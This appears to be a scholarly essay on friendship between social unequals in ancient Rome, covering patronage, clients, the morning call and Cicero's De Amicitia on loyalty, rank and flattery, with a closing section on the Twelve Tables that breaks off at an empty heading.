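# Friendship between social unequals in Rome and at early modern courts

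## Friends, patrons and clients in Rome

Romans used the word *amicitia*, "friendship", for affection between equals, political alliances, and polite ties between people of very different rank. A senator and a man who depended on him for a loan or an introduction could each call the other *amicus*, "friend". Roman moralists, letter-writers and poets wrote a good deal about what the two sides of such friendships owed each other and how a great man could tell a friend from a flatterer. Courtiers in early modern Europe read these writers and faced the same difficulties in the service of kings.

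The Roman material comes from two periods. Under the Republic, traditionally dated from 509 BC, aristocrats competed for yearly offices. Most of what historians know about their friendships concerns the Republic's last few decades. The Empire began in 27 BC, when Augustus became sole ruler in all but name, and the fullest writing on patrons and dependants dates from its first century and a half. The early modern European courts date from roughly 1500 to 1700.

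### Ranks and services

Senators ranked highest in Roman society. Below them came the equestrians, or knights, who were rich men outside the senate, and then the mass of ordinary citizens. The poorest citizens were the *proletarii*, whose only wealth, according to Konstan's *Friendship and Patronage*, was their children. Freedmen were former slaves whose old masters became their patrons. Slaves were the property of their owners.

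These ranks give only a rough guide to who depended on whom. White (1978), in *Amicitia and the Profession of Poetry in Early Imperial Rome*, points out that relations between any two men depended on their exact *dignitas*, the standing that came from age, family, wealth and honours. He finds hardly any middle ground between being a man's dependant and being his better. A knight could therefore be the lesser friend of a senator and the great friend of a schoolteacher. Many of the poets recorded as dependants seem to have been knights themselves, so dependants were not always poor.

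A patron (*patronus*) gave a less powerful client (*cliens*) protection and access, and the client gave him support and public respect. In the late Republic, according to Konstan, a client had to vote for his patron when the patron ran for office, and the patron represented him in court if necessary. The arrangement was largely informal and upheld by custom.

The lawyer and former consul Cicero describes the patron's side in more detail in *De officiis* (*On Duties*), a book of advice he addressed to his son in 44 BC. He ranks legal help highest. An orator who defends many people for free wins their gratitude and wide influence. Someone without a gift for law can still canvass for another man's appointment, testify to his character before a jury, or find him a good advocate. Rollinger (2017), in *Beyond Laelius. The Orthopraxy of Friendship in the Late Republic*, uses letters from the same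 period to compile a longer list of the favours that aristocratic friends did for each other: loans and guarantees for loans, gifts, letters of recommendation, posts on a governor's staff, and legacies.

Clients and lesser friends could seldom match any of this in kind, but they could give their time. They called at the great man's house, walked with him to the forum and stood by him in public. Rollinger notes that a politician with a large crowd around him looked more powerful and stood a better chance with voters. But the exchange was less one-sided than the words "patron" and "client" suggest. In the circles White studied, dependants also gave presents to their superiors, the two sometimes exchanged dinners, and they took turns reciting verse and applauding.

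Romans had two words for a service of this kind. An *officium* was a duty owed because of the relationship, and a *beneficium* was a favour freely given that still created an expectation of return. Aristocrats preferred to speak of *beneficia*, but Rollinger warns against taking this preference too literally, because a friend who refused to help was almost unheard of.

### What counts as patronage

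Most historians who study these ties start from Richard Saller's definition of patronage. In *Introduction* (Saller 2009), the opening chapter of a book first published in 1982, he borrows a formula from an anthropologist of the modern Mediterranean and derives three conditions from it. Patronage involves a reciprocal exchange of goods and services. It is personal and lasts for some time, which separates it from a sale in the market. It is also asymmetrical, in that the two parties are of unequal status and give different kinds of things, which separates it from friendship between equals.

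A great many Roman friendships meet these conditions. For example, a senator might find a younger man a post on a general's staff, and the younger man might then call on him at dawn for years and escort him to the forum. Services pass in both directions, the tie is personal and lasting, and the two give different things because only the senator has influence. They count as patron and client whatever they call each other. Two senators of equal weight who lend each other money and plead each other's cases do not, however businesslike they are about it. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Patronage*, Saller concluded that *amicus*, *beneficium*, *officium* and similar words are signs of patronage wherever the parties were unequal.

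White argued that the words "patron" and "patronage" only cause embarrassment when applied to poets and their rich friends, and that the ordinary code of manners between *amici* fully explains how Roman society treated poets. He added that "patronage" goes back to a French coinage, and that the one Latin *patronagium* he could trace, in a text of 1448, had evidently come from French. Saller (2009), in *The language and ideology of patronage*, replies that although Romans called men of varying status *amici*, it does not follow that all their friendships were of one kind or obeyed one code of conduct.

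Rollinger objects to the blanket term "patronage" for a different reason. He says that Cicero and his contemporaries never used *amicus* and *cliens* as synonyms, so historians who use one term for both lose a distinction that mattered to them. He also admits that the line is hard to draw. A modern reader would class some of the people who wrote to Cicero as clients based on their wealth and power, though the letters do not use the word.

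These positions are closer than they look. Saller's conditions concern what two people exchanged and how far apart they were in status, and a historian can often establish both from a letter or an inscription. The conditions don't cover whether the two were fond of each other, and scholars still dispute whether *amicitia* in general rested on affection or on exchange. A man could be a client by Saller's test and also a sincere friend.

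### Why nobody wished to be a client

Among cultivated people the word "client" was close to an insult. White describes *clientes* as "the almost faceless numbers in the outer reaches of a man's acquaintance", whereas anyone the great man knew personally was his *amicus* or *sodalis* (companion). Even under the Republic, speakers seem to have avoided *clientela*, which meant a man's clients collectively or his bond with them, except when talking politics. *Patronus* was also used narrowly, for the former master of a freedman, an advocate in relation to the person he defended, or the protector of a town. White knows only one clear case outside such settings where a writer pairs *patronus* with *cliens*. It is in Horace's *Epistles*, where the client, Volteius Mena, is an ex-slave who may be slipping into the way he used to address his old master.

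The word *cliens* was awkward because it made the inequality explicit. Rollinger cites Aulus Gellius, writing in the second century AD, for whom clients are people who have given themselves into the *fides* and protection of others. *Fides* means good faith, the reliability that each side owed the other, but a person could also enter into someone's *fides*, which meant conceding that he needed protection. Talk of *amicitia*, by contrast, evoked equality and left differences of rank implicit. In his letters Cicero avoids the word *patronus*, and his correspondents very rarely write *cliens*. Where they do, Rollinger advises caution about taking them at their word.

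In the second book of *De officiis*, Cicero discusses whom a man should help. He observes that people claim to look at character but then help a rich man before a deserving poor one, because they expect a quicker return. He thinks this is a mistake even for someone who wants a return. A poor man of good character cannot repay in kind, but he is grateful, plays down whatever service he manages to do in return, and shows his gratitude to possible future helpers as well. Other honest people of humble station also come to see his defender as their own protector.

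The rich and honoured, by contrast, do not want to be under an obligation, according to Cicero. They believe they do a benefactor a favour by accepting his, and they suspect he will want something in return. They find it "bitter as death" to have accepted a patron or to be called clients. Cicero was a patron advising future patrons, and he describes the poor man as grateful partly to argue that helping him benefits the patron. His testimony about the well-off is harder to dismiss, since he spent his career defending such people and was describing his own circle to his son.

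Romans could call a social unequal a "friend" and add an adjective to mark the difference in rank. Men of lesser rank spoke of their "great friends" (*magni amici*) or "powerful friends" (*amici potentes*). Konstan reads these phrases as a sign that deference and condescension often persisted between friends across class lines. Other words described what the lesser friend did. A *comes* accompanied the rich man on his way, and a *convictor* was a guest at his table. *Cultor*, from the verb *colere* (to tend or pay court to), could be used as an equivalent of *cliens*. Ancient scholars even derived *cliens* from *colere*, and White thinks that classical authors already assumed the connection.

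### The morning call

The *salutatio* was the morning call at a great man's house. Callers gathered at dawn, waited to be let in and greeted the owner, and some then went with him to the forum. Under the Empire, poorer callers might receive a small handout, the *sportula*. The custom was so ordinary that many authors mention it only to indicate the time of day. *Prima Luce* (Fee 2011) quotes the historian Cassius Dio on a consul named Norbanus, a devoted trumpeter who wanted to play at daybreak, when a crowd was already near his house.

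Goldbeck's *Salutationes* (2010), the first full history of the custom, concludes that most of those callers were not clients in any strict sense, according to a review in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*. Few were firm dependents of the man they visited, and few were friends of the kind that philosophers praised, but they behaved as if they were one or the other. Onlookers could not know which callers would vote for the master of the house, but they could see how many had come, and a full house was proof of his standing. Late Republican politicians also used the call to recruit voters.

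Under the emperors the popular assemblies no longer elected the magistrates, and ordinary callers became much less useful to powerful men. The calls continued, but according to Goldbeck they now served mainly to display rank, and hosts stressed the distance between themselves and their humbler visitors more openly. People with a request for the emperor called on those he listened to, including women and freedmen. Less distinguished members of the elite kept up an appearance of importance by paying people to visit them.

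Hosts also sorted their callers. The best-known account is in *On Benefits* (*De beneficiis*), a treatise on favours and gratitude by the philosopher Seneca, who had been tutor and adviser to the emperor Nero. Seneca argues that even a man who has everything lacks a friend who will tell him the truth, and that he will not find one in the books of names carried by his *nomenclator*, the slave who told him who people were. He calls dividing friends into classes an old trick of kings and those who imitate them. He says that Gaius Gracchus, the reforming tribune of 123 and 122 BC, and soon after him Livius Drusus were the first at Rome to receive some people in private, some in select company and the rest in a general reception. In his view, such men had friends of the first and second rank but no true ones, and a house with a throng at its door holds "many men, but no friends of their patron".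 He asks how a caller can speak freely to a host if all he may do is wait his turn and give the same greeting as a complete stranger.

Seneca's story about Gracchus may not be reliable history. Seneca wrote about 180 years after Gracchus and cites no authority, and the story suits his case, since it makes the grading of friends look like a royal habit that ambitious politicians brought into a free state. Goldbeck still treats Gracchus as a turning point. He suggests that Gracchus took an older custom of visits connected with legal advice and used it to gather political supporters, after which rival aristocrats had to fill their own halls. But Goldbeck concedes that the sources allow only an argument from plausibility, and his reviewer thinks he sometimes trusts them too far. The evidence that hosts ranked their visitors in Seneca's own day is much stronger, because he describes it as something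 his readers could see in any great house. Hosts also ranked visitors in finer ways. Rollinger mentions the length and warmth of the greeting and the places on the dining couches, which any Roman of that class could understand at a glance.

### Who wrote the evidence

Moral treatises, private letters, poems, legal texts and inscriptions survive from Rome, and the courts of Europe add conduct books and administrative records. This evidence is unevenly distributed. Fee has little evidence for the *salutatio* under the Republic except Cicero, who received callers and sought votes. Seneca and the younger Pliny, a senator whose letters are a main source for the early second century, were also the social superiors in most of their friendships. Their remarks on contented inferiors are therefore weaker evidence. Pliny's description of the emperor Trajan's visitors as "carefree and happy", for example,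 comes from a formal speech praising Trajan.

Poets come closest to giving the weaker party's view, but they had an audience to amuse and hosts to please. Martial, who complained more than anyone about the climb to a patron's door, described himself as at once poor and a knight of some note. Inscriptions provide evidence about a few other people. Fee uses three that relate to the morning call to work out how Romans classed their callers. Two are from Rome in the first and second centuries AD, and the third is a fourth-century edict from Numidia in North Africa. She has no testimony from citizens at the bottom of society, and she says that nobody can be certain what they thought of the custom.

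## Cicero's treatise on friendship and differences of rank

Cicero's *De Amicitia* (*On Friendship*, translated by William Falconer in 1923) is the fullest discussion of friendship that survives from the Roman Republic. Cicero wrote it in 44 BC, in the months after a group of senators killed the dictator Julius Caesar. Several of the killers had been Caesar's friends, so Romans of Cicero's class were arguing about what a man owed a powerful friend and what he owed the state. In an entry for Tulliana, an online guide to work on Cicero, Pagnotta reads the treatise as part of Cicero's effort to restore the shared values that he hoped would hold a free Republic together.

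Cicero set the conversation in 129 BC, 85 years before he wrote the treatise. The main speaker is Gaius Laelius, a former consul, whose friend Scipio Aemilianus, the general who destroyed Carthage, had died a few days earlier. Laelius's sons-in-law, Fannius and Scaevola, ask how he is bearing the loss and then ask him to explain friendship. Cicero claims that Scaevola repeated the conversation to him. Cicero's father had placed him with Scaevola when he was a teenager, and he stayed at the old man's side whenever he could. Andrew Peabody explains in the notes to *De Amicitia, Scipio's Dream* (a nineteenth-century translation, republished by Project Gutenberg in 2003) that young men commonly trained for public life this way and that eminent men considered it an honour to have such followers. By his own account, Cicero therefore learned about friendship while he was the junior party in an unequal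 one.

Cicero tells his readers to imagine that Laelius is speaking, and says he chose him because his friendship with Scipio was famous. The treatise is good evidence for what Cicero, at 62, wanted men of his own class to think, but not for what Laelius thought.

### What friendship is, and who is capable of it

In paragraph 20 Laelius defines friendship as "an accord in all things, human and divine, conjoined with mutual goodwill and affection". Cicero uses goodwill to distinguish friendship from kinship, because a man who dislikes his brother still has a brother, but friendship cannot exist without goodwill. Laelius adds that nature ties all human beings together to some degree, and that the tie grows stronger with closeness, until only two people or a few share the kind that counts as friendship.

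This definition does not mention rank or wealth, so a senator and a schoolteacher could meet it by agreeing about most things and being fond of each other. But agreement is harder to interpret between unequals. If a man who needs a senator's help always shares the senator's opinions, an observer cannot tell from his behaviour whether he holds them sincerely or picked them up because he needs the help. Cicero runs into this problem later, when he discusses flattery.

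Peabody doubted that friends need such close agreement, and he gave Cicero himself as a counterexample. Cicero dedicated the treatise to his closest friend, Atticus, an Epicurean who kept out of politics, whereas Cicero was unhappy whenever he was out of politics and attacked the Epicureans at every opportunity.

Laelius also holds that friendship can exist only among good men. The stricter Stoics taught that only a perfectly wise man is good and that no such man had yet lived. Laelius rejects this standard and counts as good those who have shown loyalty, uprightness, fairness and generosity, who are free from greed and insolence, and whose character is steady. He argues that friendship starts with admiration for another person's character and that loyalty keeps it going, which Cicero thinks is impossible for a devious man. People without virtue may believe they have friends, but they discover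 their mistake when disaster tests those friends.

As examples of men who are good by an everyday standard, Laelius names Fabricius, Curius and Coruncanius, heroes of the early third century BC, and then Paulus, Cato, Gallus, Scipio and Philus, who meet "the ordinary standard of life". All eight had been consuls, holders of the highest yearly office in Rome. A farmer could have every quality on Laelius's list, but the good men Laelius names all come from his own class.

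### Whether friendship comes from need

Clients attached themselves to patrons because they needed protection, money or a hearing. Laelius argues in paragraphs 26 to 32 that real friendship does not begin like this. He asks whether people want friends because they are weak and need each other's help, or whether friendship has an older cause in human nature. He accepts that friends exchange services, but asks whether the services or the affection came first.

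Cicero starts with the word for friendship, which he derives from *amor*, love. People often extract favours from someone they only pretend to like, he says, so favours cannot be what makes a friendship genuine. He then points to the love that animals show their young for a time, the love between parents and children, and the affection people feel for good men they have never met. Romans still thought kindly of Fabricius and Curius, who were long dead. They hated Hannibal for his cruelty but did not much resent Pyrrhus, the Greek king who had invaded Italy, because he had behaved honourably. Nobody expected a favour from any of these men. If good character attracts people at such a distance, Cicero reasons, it will attract them more strongly in someone they know well.

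Laelius then argues that if need caused friendship, the people with the least would be the best at it. But in his experience, the men who depend on nobody are the ones who seek out friends and keep them. He and Scipio did not need each other. They admired each other, and the advantages followed. A friendship that rested on advantages would end when they did, whereas he believes that real friendships last forever.

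Laelius's argument about people with the least is weak, because someone who thinks that friendship comes from need would agree that the weak want friends more than the strong do. Cicero knew this, since in paragraph 46 he reports that some philosophers held that women look to friends for support more than men do, the poor more than the rich, and the unfortunate more than the fortunate. Laelius answers them with sarcasm. He also appeals to social standing, complaining that those who trace friendship to need give it "a lowly pedigree" and make it "the daughter of poverty and want", which is how a Roman noble might have insulted a rival's family.

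The dispute affects anyone who entered a friendship with someone of higher rank. On Laelius's account, a man who calls on a senator because he needs a lawyer is not yet his friend, whatever the two call each other. But Laelius also says that love grows stronger when a person receives a kindness, sees that the other cares for him and spends time with him. He admits that he could not have shown his devotion to Scipio if Scipio had never needed his advice at home or his help on campaign. A tie that began with a favour could presumably turn into real friendship, but Cicero gives no example. In *De officiis*, which he finished later the same year, the deserving poor man does receive the favour first, but Cicero was discussing gratitude and influence there, not affection.

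### Why tyrants have no friends

Laelius asks who would accept unlimited wealth on condition that he loved nobody and nobody loved him. He says that tyrants live like this, because nobody can love a man he fears or a man he believes fears him. People court a tyrant and pretend to love him for as long as it benefits them. Cicero repeats a remark attributed to Tarquin the Proud, the last king of Rome. On his way into exile, Tarquin said he had finally learned which of his friends were true and which false, because he could no longer reward or punish any of them. Laelius doubts that such an arrogant man had any true friends.

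The remark implies that a ruler cannot tell his sincere friends from the people who want something from him until he loses power, because both behave alike as long as he can reward and punish.

Laelius extends the point beyond kings, saying that great power often prevents faithful friendship because success makes men wilful and they drop their old friends for new ones. He blames this more on the powerful man's character than on the power itself, so he sees no difficulty in Scipio's case, though Scipio was the most famous man in Rome and could help a friend to the consulship. Laelius never considers that, by Tarquin's reasoning, Scipio could not have been certain of his friends either. Many readers in 44 BC must also have thought of Caesar, whose friends had praised him and accepted his favours before some of them killed him.

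### Rules for friends of different rank

In paragraphs 69 to 73, Laelius explains how unequal friends should treat each other. The most important rule, in Falconer's translation, is that "superior and inferior should stand on an equality", which seems to put the duty on both of them. Konstan's translation, "it is crucial to be a peer to one's inferior", makes it plain that Cicero is telling the superior to come down to his friend's level.

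Cicero's model is Scipio, who never put himself above Philus, Rupilius, Mummius or his friends of lower rank. He treated his brother Quintus Maximus as his superior because Maximus was older, although Laelius considers Maximus a distinguished man but by no means Scipio's equal. Scipio also wanted all his friends to gain standing through him. Cicero writes that anyone with an advantage in character, intellect or fortune should do the same and share it with the people close to him.

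The superior must therefore raise his friend as well as come down to him. Some people spoil friendships by thinking that others look down on them. Laelius says, rather harshly, that this seldom happens except to people who believe they deserve it, but he still tells the superior to cure them of the idea by actions as well as words. This follows from his earlier argument that a man should not value his friend at the friend's own estimate, because some people are too despondent to hope for anything better, and a friend should lift them out of it. Affection should not hold a friend back either. In Greek legend, Neoptolemus could not have taken Troy if he had listened to Lycomedes, who had brought him up and begged him in tears to stay.

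The inferior should also not resent a friend who surpasses him in intellect, fortune or position. Laelius finds that many people do, and that they are always complaining, especially if they can point to some service of theirs that took effort. He calls people who keep bringing up their own services disagreeable. The man who received a service should remember it, and the man who performed it should not mention it. Falconer compares this with Seneca's later rule in *On Benefits* that the giver should forget a favour at once and the receiver should never forget it.

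Cicero's rule against mentioning the favours one has done for a friend applies to both friends, but it disadvantages the weaker one more. A patron who follows it loses little, because other people can see the posts and legal help he has provided. A lesser friend's services were mostly hours of attendance, which were easy to overlook. If he may not mention them, he depends entirely on the other man's memory and has no polite way to remind him. Cicero does protect him in one respect, by rejecting the idea that friends should match each other's services exactly, which he compares to keeping an account of debts and credits. A poor man who cannot repay in kind is therefore not a worse friend.

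Finally, Laelius says that a man should do as much for each friend as he can, but no more than the friend can bear. Scipio made Publius Rupilius consul but could not do the same for Rupilius's brother Lucius. Even a man who could grant any honour would have to consider whether his friend could handle it. This is sensible advice about public office, since an incompetent consul could lose an army. It also leaves the superior to judge what his friend is capable of, and Cicero does not suggest that he ask the friend.

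Rollinger thinks that few, if any, real friendships matched the treatise's ideal, but that the ideal still influenced how aristocrats behaved. They wrote to each other as affectionate equals but continued to rank their guests, and he thinks nobody meant the claim of equality to hide differences of rank entirely.

### Who Scipio's lesser friends were

These friends differed little in rank. Quintus Maximus was consul in 145 BC, Laelius himself in 140, Philus in 136 and Rupilius in 132. Mummius was probably Spurius Mummius, whose brother Lucius sacked Corinth as consul in 146. Scipio was more famous than any of them, but a poor citizen would have thought them all equally remote. Laelius also mentions friends of lower rank but doesn't name any.

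Rupilius is the best evidence that a lesser friend could gain by following these rules, because he became consul and Laelius gives Scipio the credit. He may also have risen a long way, since Valerius Maximus, who collected anecdotes in the first century AD, says that he had once worked for tax contractors in Sicily. But one man's career is weak evidence for a general claim about dependants, and Laelius himself says that a man cannot raise all his friends to the highest office. Laelius also says that true friendship is very hard to find among men in public life, since hardly anyone prefers his friend's advancement to his own.

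Laelius was the lesser man in his friendship with Scipio. He says Scipio loved him perhaps because Scipio had a fairly good opinion of his character. In their commentary *Cicero. Laelius de Amicitia* (2024), quoted in a 2026 review in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, Volk and Zetzel call this remark self-deprecating. Laelius recommends this tone to inferiors, and it came easily to him as a former consul whose friend had treated him as an equal.

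Two playwrights of humbler origin appear in the treatise. Laelius calls Pacuvius his guest and friend, and Terence his *familiaris*, or intimate friend. Konstan thinks it at least plausible that Terence came to Rome as a slave from the area around Carthage, as the biographer Suetonius claimed. Terence became close to Scipio and Laelius, and his rivals spread the story that noble friends helped him write his plays. In the prologue to *Adelphoe* (*The Brothers*), he answers through an actor that he takes the charge as the greatest praise, since these men please everyone in Rome. If Suetonius was right, this friendship crossed about as wide a gap as Roman society contained. Cicero could have used it to test his rules, but Laelius mentions it only to introduce a quotation.

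Konstan concludes that Cicero took class differences for granted and still regarded friendships across them as genuine. This is right for the men Laelius names, but Cicero tells us much less about friendships with people further down the social scale. Aristotle was stricter. He quoted the Greek jingle that Konstan renders as "amity is parity" and thought that friendship fails when two people are as far apart as an ordinary man and a king.

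### Slaves as friends

Laelius advises people to choose their friends once they are mature. A man should not keep his boyhood companions as his closest friends just because they once hunted or played ball together. If the length of an acquaintance settled the matter, he says, nurses and the slaves who took us to school would have the strongest claim. He says we should not neglect them, but should regard them in an entirely different way.

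Cicero assumes without argument that his readers will find the idea of a nurse as one's dearest friend absurd, and he uses the absurdity to make a point about age. He then reasons that people of different character have different tastes and so cannot stay friends, but this would exclude a slave only if slaves had worse characters or different tastes. A few paragraphs earlier, Laelius speaks warmly of heroes in legend who lived for years as servants, learned that they were sons of gods or kings, and went on loving the shepherds who had raised them. So Cicero could approve of lasting affection for a humble person, but he called it the affection a son has for his parents and did not call it friendship.

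Other Romans applied the word "friend" to slaves. In Plautus's comedy *Captivi* (*The Captives*), staged about 150 years before Cicero wrote, a slave who has changed places with his master begs him to "keep me as your friend forever", as Konstan points out. The best-known statement is in Letter 47 by Seneca, who wrote a century after Cicero. Seneca tells his friend Lucilius that he is glad to hear Lucilius lives on familiar terms with his slaves. When people object that they are only slaves, Seneca answers that they are human beings, share our roof, and are humble friends. They are even our fellow slaves, he says, because fortune has the same power over everyone. He had seen the former master of Callistus, a freedman who had become powerful at the emperor's court, stand at Callistus's door and fail to get in.

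Seneca also argues that a man forms his own character but gets his job by chance, so Lucilius should choose which slaves to invite to his table by their character. Lucilius need not look for friends only in the forum and the senate house, because he may find some at home.

Seneca is more generous than Cicero, but he addresses his advice to masters. A master decides which slaves are worthy of his friendship, and they cannot refuse it or leave. Seneca denies that he is calling on slaves to claim their freedom, and wants them to respect their master instead of fearing him. An imaginary critic asks whether slaves are to pay their respects like clients and morning callers, and Seneca replies that what is enough for a god is enough for a master. He adds that love and fear do not mix. Laelius had used the same principle to show that tyrants have no friends. The principle also weakens Seneca's argument,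 because a slave whose friend could sell him or have him beaten had good reason to be afraid, and Seneca offers no remedy except the master's good behaviour. Even the adjective "humble" marks the difference of rank, as "great" did when a dependant spoke of his great friends.

### How far loyalty should go

According to Cicero, loyalty (*fides*) makes a friendship last. A loyal man does not enjoy accusing his friend, does not believe other people's accusations against him, and is not even suspicious of him. This raises the question of what he should do when his friend really is in the wrong.

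Laelius's test case is Gaius Blossius of Cumae, a town near Naples whose people, Falconer notes, did not yet have full Roman citizenship. Falconer calls him a "protégé" of Scaevola's family. Peabody calls him their "guest", because the Latin *hospes* meant either party in a lasting bond of hospitality between households. Though an outsider, Blossius had powerful Roman friends, including Tiberius Gracchus, the tribune of 133 BC, who tried to redistribute public land and was killed that year by a group of senators and their followers.

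In 132 BC the consuls, Laenas and Rupilius, held an inquiry into Gracchus's supporters, with Laelius as an adviser. Scipio had helped Rupilius win the consulship. Blossius came to Laelius to ask for pardon, pleading that he had thought so highly of Gracchus that he felt obliged to do whatever Gracchus wanted. Laelius asked whether he would have set fire to the Capitol, the hill where Rome's chief temple stood, if Gracchus had wanted him to. Blossius replied that Gracchus would never have asked for that, but when Laelius pressed him, he said he would have obeyed.

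Laelius calls this remark impious and claims that Blossius led Gracchus's madness and did not merely follow it. Blossius fled to Asia, joined a king at war with Rome, and killed himself after the king's defeat. Cicero concludes that a man cannot excuse a wrong by saying he did it for a friend. The friend loved him because he believed him to be virtuous, and the friendship can hardly survive if he abandons virtue. Volk and Zetzel point out that the Latin verb for "abandon" here also means to revolt or defect, which suits Gracchus because, in Laelius's view, he had revolted against the commonwealth.

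Blossius's first answer, that Gracchus would never have asked him to harm the state, deserves more credit than Laelius gives it. Shortly afterwards Laelius himself says that one cannot even suspect four heroes of the third century BC of asking a friend to break his word or harm the state. Blossius differs from these men in his second answer, where he admits that he would have done what Gracchus asked. They would have thought it as wrong to grant such a request as to make it.

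The Greek biographer Plutarch, who wrote around AD 100, gives Blossius a better answer. Blossius says it would have been right to burn the Capitol if Gracchus had ordered it, because Gracchus would not have given the order unless it was good for the people. This Blossius trusts his friend's judgement too far, but he does not put his friend above right and wrong. He also goes free. Cicero's version is not neutral, because he thought the Gracchi had endangered the Republic and he told the story through a man who had helped to investigate their supporters.

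From this case Laelius draws a law, in paragraph 40, that friends should "neither ask dishonourable things, nor do them, if asked." It binds both friends, but the ban on asking matters most for the stronger one, because his requests are hard to turn down. Laelius had learned from Scipio that people who ask for something wrong and are refused accuse the other man of betraying the friendship, and that lifelong hatred can follow. A senator could survive that hatred, but a dependant might lose his only protector.

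Cicero's Laelius insists that those who follow a friend into crimes against the state deserve punishment as much as those who lead. How far loyalty to a friend should go was a pressing question in 44 BC, when Gaius Matius, for example, had to defend his loyalty to the dead Caesar in a letter to Cicero. For lesser troubles, such as a change of taste or a political disagreement, Laelius advises friends to let the friendship fade slowly, quoting the elder Cato's saying that friendships should be unravelled rather than torn apart.

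### An exception to the law

In paragraph 61 Laelius seems to take back part of his law. He says friends of good character should share everything. If one of them wants something "not altogether honourable" and his life or reputation depends on it, the other should turn aside from the straight path to help him, provided utter disgrace does not follow. Falconer remarks in a note that this apparently conflicts with paragraph 40.

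Peabody tries to reconcile the two by supposing that Cicero had trials in mind, where life and reputation were most often at stake. In *De officiis* Cicero says that a judge whose friend comes before him may hope that the friend has a good case, and may fix the date to suit him as far as the law allows, but must give an honest verdict on his oath. Cicero also accepts, with some hesitation, that an advocate may sometimes defend a guilty man who is not utterly depraved. Peabody thinks it fair to use *De officiis* to interpret the earlier work, because Cicero wrote them within months of each other and in *De officiis* refers his readers to the earlier one for his views on friendship.

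Peabody adds a story from Aulus Gellius about Chilo, whom some Greeks counted among the Seven Sages. Chilo was one of three judges when a friend stood trial for his life. He voted to convict, as he believed he should, but he persuaded the other two to acquit. On the last day of his life he said that this was the only thing on his conscience.

This reading is plausible, and it fits a society in which legal defence was the most valuable thing a patron could offer. But Laelius does not limit the exception to the courts. Gellius complained that Cicero had not explained what kind of departure from the straight path he meant, or how wrong the friend's wish could be. Cicero is consistent if he rules out every plainly dishonourable act, above all acts against the state, and tolerates smaller irregularities when a friend is in serious danger. He leaves readers to decide which kind of act a particular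 request involves.

### Rebuke and flattery

Laelius also says that friends should speak up when they see each other going wrong, giving advice freely and, if necessary, severely (paragraph 44). From paragraph 88 he explains how. Friends often have to rebuke each other, he says, and should take a rebuke well when it comes from goodwill.

Cicero's speaker Laelius quotes a line of Terence: "Complaisance gets us friends, plain speaking, hate." The Latin for "complaisance" is *obsequium*, a readiness to go along with someone's wishes. Falconer notes that Romans usually thought this a good quality, although in this line it comes close to flattery. Laelius concedes that the truth can make people hate us, but he thinks *obsequium* does more damage, because a man whose friends indulge his faults goes headlong to ruin. He says a rebuke should be free of harshness and insult, and *obsequium* should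 extend to courtesy but not to flattery. Flattery is unworthy of a free man, let alone a friend, because "we live in one way with a tyrant and in another with a friend" (paragraph 89).

People agree with a tyrant because they fear him. Someone who always agrees with his friend is treating him as a tyrant, and the friend could conclude that people fear him. A lesser friend therefore has a right to be frank and is at fault if he stays silent. Cicero says little about what the lesser friend should do if the great man takes offence. He only observes that people are absurd to be annoyed at the reproof when they ought to be annoyed at the fault. He adds Cato's saying that some men get more good from bitter enemies than from sweet-seeming friends, because the enemies often tell them the truth and the friends never do.

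Laelius's example of a flatterer is Gnatho, a hanger-on in Terence's comedy *The Eunuch*, who has decided to say no whenever his patron says no and yes whenever he says yes. Gnatho meets half of Laelius's definition of a friend because he agrees with his patron about everything, but he lacks the goodwill and has no settled opinions of his own. Laelius says that friendship makes one soul out of several, and that it cannot do so with a man whose soul changes to suit someone else's expression or nod.

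People of high standing can be flatterers too. Laelius says that many people resemble Gnatho, the flatterer in Terence's play, but stand above him in birth, fortune and reputation, and that their position makes them dangerous. The listener is also at fault. The hangers-on in comedy would not be funny without boastful soldiers to flatter. When Terence's soldier asks whether a woman called Thais sent him many thanks, "many" would have been a sufficient answer, but Gnatho says "millions". In Laelius's view, flattery can harm only those who enjoy it, and they are the people who would rather seem good than be good.

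He believes that a careful man can tell a flatterer from a friend, as he can tell any imitation from the real thing. His evidence is that even an ignorant assembly can usually tell a demagogue from a serious statesman. When Gaius Papirius Carbo tried to charm the people into allowing tribunes to stand for re-election, they rejected his bill after Scipio spoke against it. This is weak evidence, because the assembly heard Scipio as well as Carbo, whereas a great man at home might hear only from people who wanted something. Falconer also notes that the bill came up again some time after 129 BC and passed.

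Laelius admits that one kind of flatterer is very hard to recognise. Any sensible man notices open flattery, but the cunning flatterer "often fawns even by opposing". He pretends to quarrel, holds out for a while and then gives in, so that his victim believes he has seen further into the matter. The trick works best on a man who has learned to distrust people who always agree with him, because he will value anyone who argues back. He might become suspicious if the other man lost every argument, but a sincere friend of lower rank might also give way often, out of politeness or because he had changed his mind. Laelius warns his listeners to be on their guard but offers no way to tell the flatterer from the friend. Plutarch later tried to provide one in an essay of tests.

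## What law and custom required of patrons and clients

In Cicero's treatise, a great man treats his lesser friends well because he has a good character, and nobody can make him do it. Clients and freed slaves had a little more to rely on. Roman writers list duties that they and their patrons owed each other, and a few of these were set by statute. Such duties help the weaker party only if somebody will enforce them, and for most of the Roman rules it is hard to say who that was.

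### The curse on a dishonest patron

The oldest rule comes from the Twelve Tables, the law code that a Roman commission drew up around 450 BC. Under it, a patron who defrauded his client became *sacer*. A man who was *sacer* belonged to a god, and killing him was not murder. The word for the patron's offence, *fraus*, could mean any kind of harm in early Latin, so the rule may have covered more than cheating over money. No surviving fragment of the code sets the same penalty for a dishonest client.

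The original tablets of the Twelve Tables disappeared early, so modern editors reconstruct the code from later quotations. They know the clause against defrauding a client from Servius, who wrote a commentary on Virgil around AD 400. In the *Aeneid*, Virgil places men who defrauded a client among the sinners of the underworld, with those who hated their brothers or struck a parent. Servius explains the line by quoting the code, and adds that deceiving a client is as bad as deceiving a son. His quotation is probably accurate despite its late date, since Cicero says that the boys of his generation had to learn the Twelve Tables by heart.

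No surviving author names a patron who died under the curse, and the clause did not assign an official to enforce it. A client who killed his patron and cited the curse in his defence would have had to convince other powerful men that the fraud had happened. Suing a patron was not much easier. The English text in Ancient History Sourcebook's *The Twelve Tables, c. 450 BCE* requires a man to go before the magistrate when someone summons him. If he refuses, the person summoning him calls bystanders to witness and takes him by force. A farmer could do this to another farmer, but hardly to a patrician with a house full of dependants. By Virgil's time, more than 400 years after the code, educated Romans may have thought of the offence mainly as one for the gods to punish.

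### The duties in Dionysius of Halicarnassus

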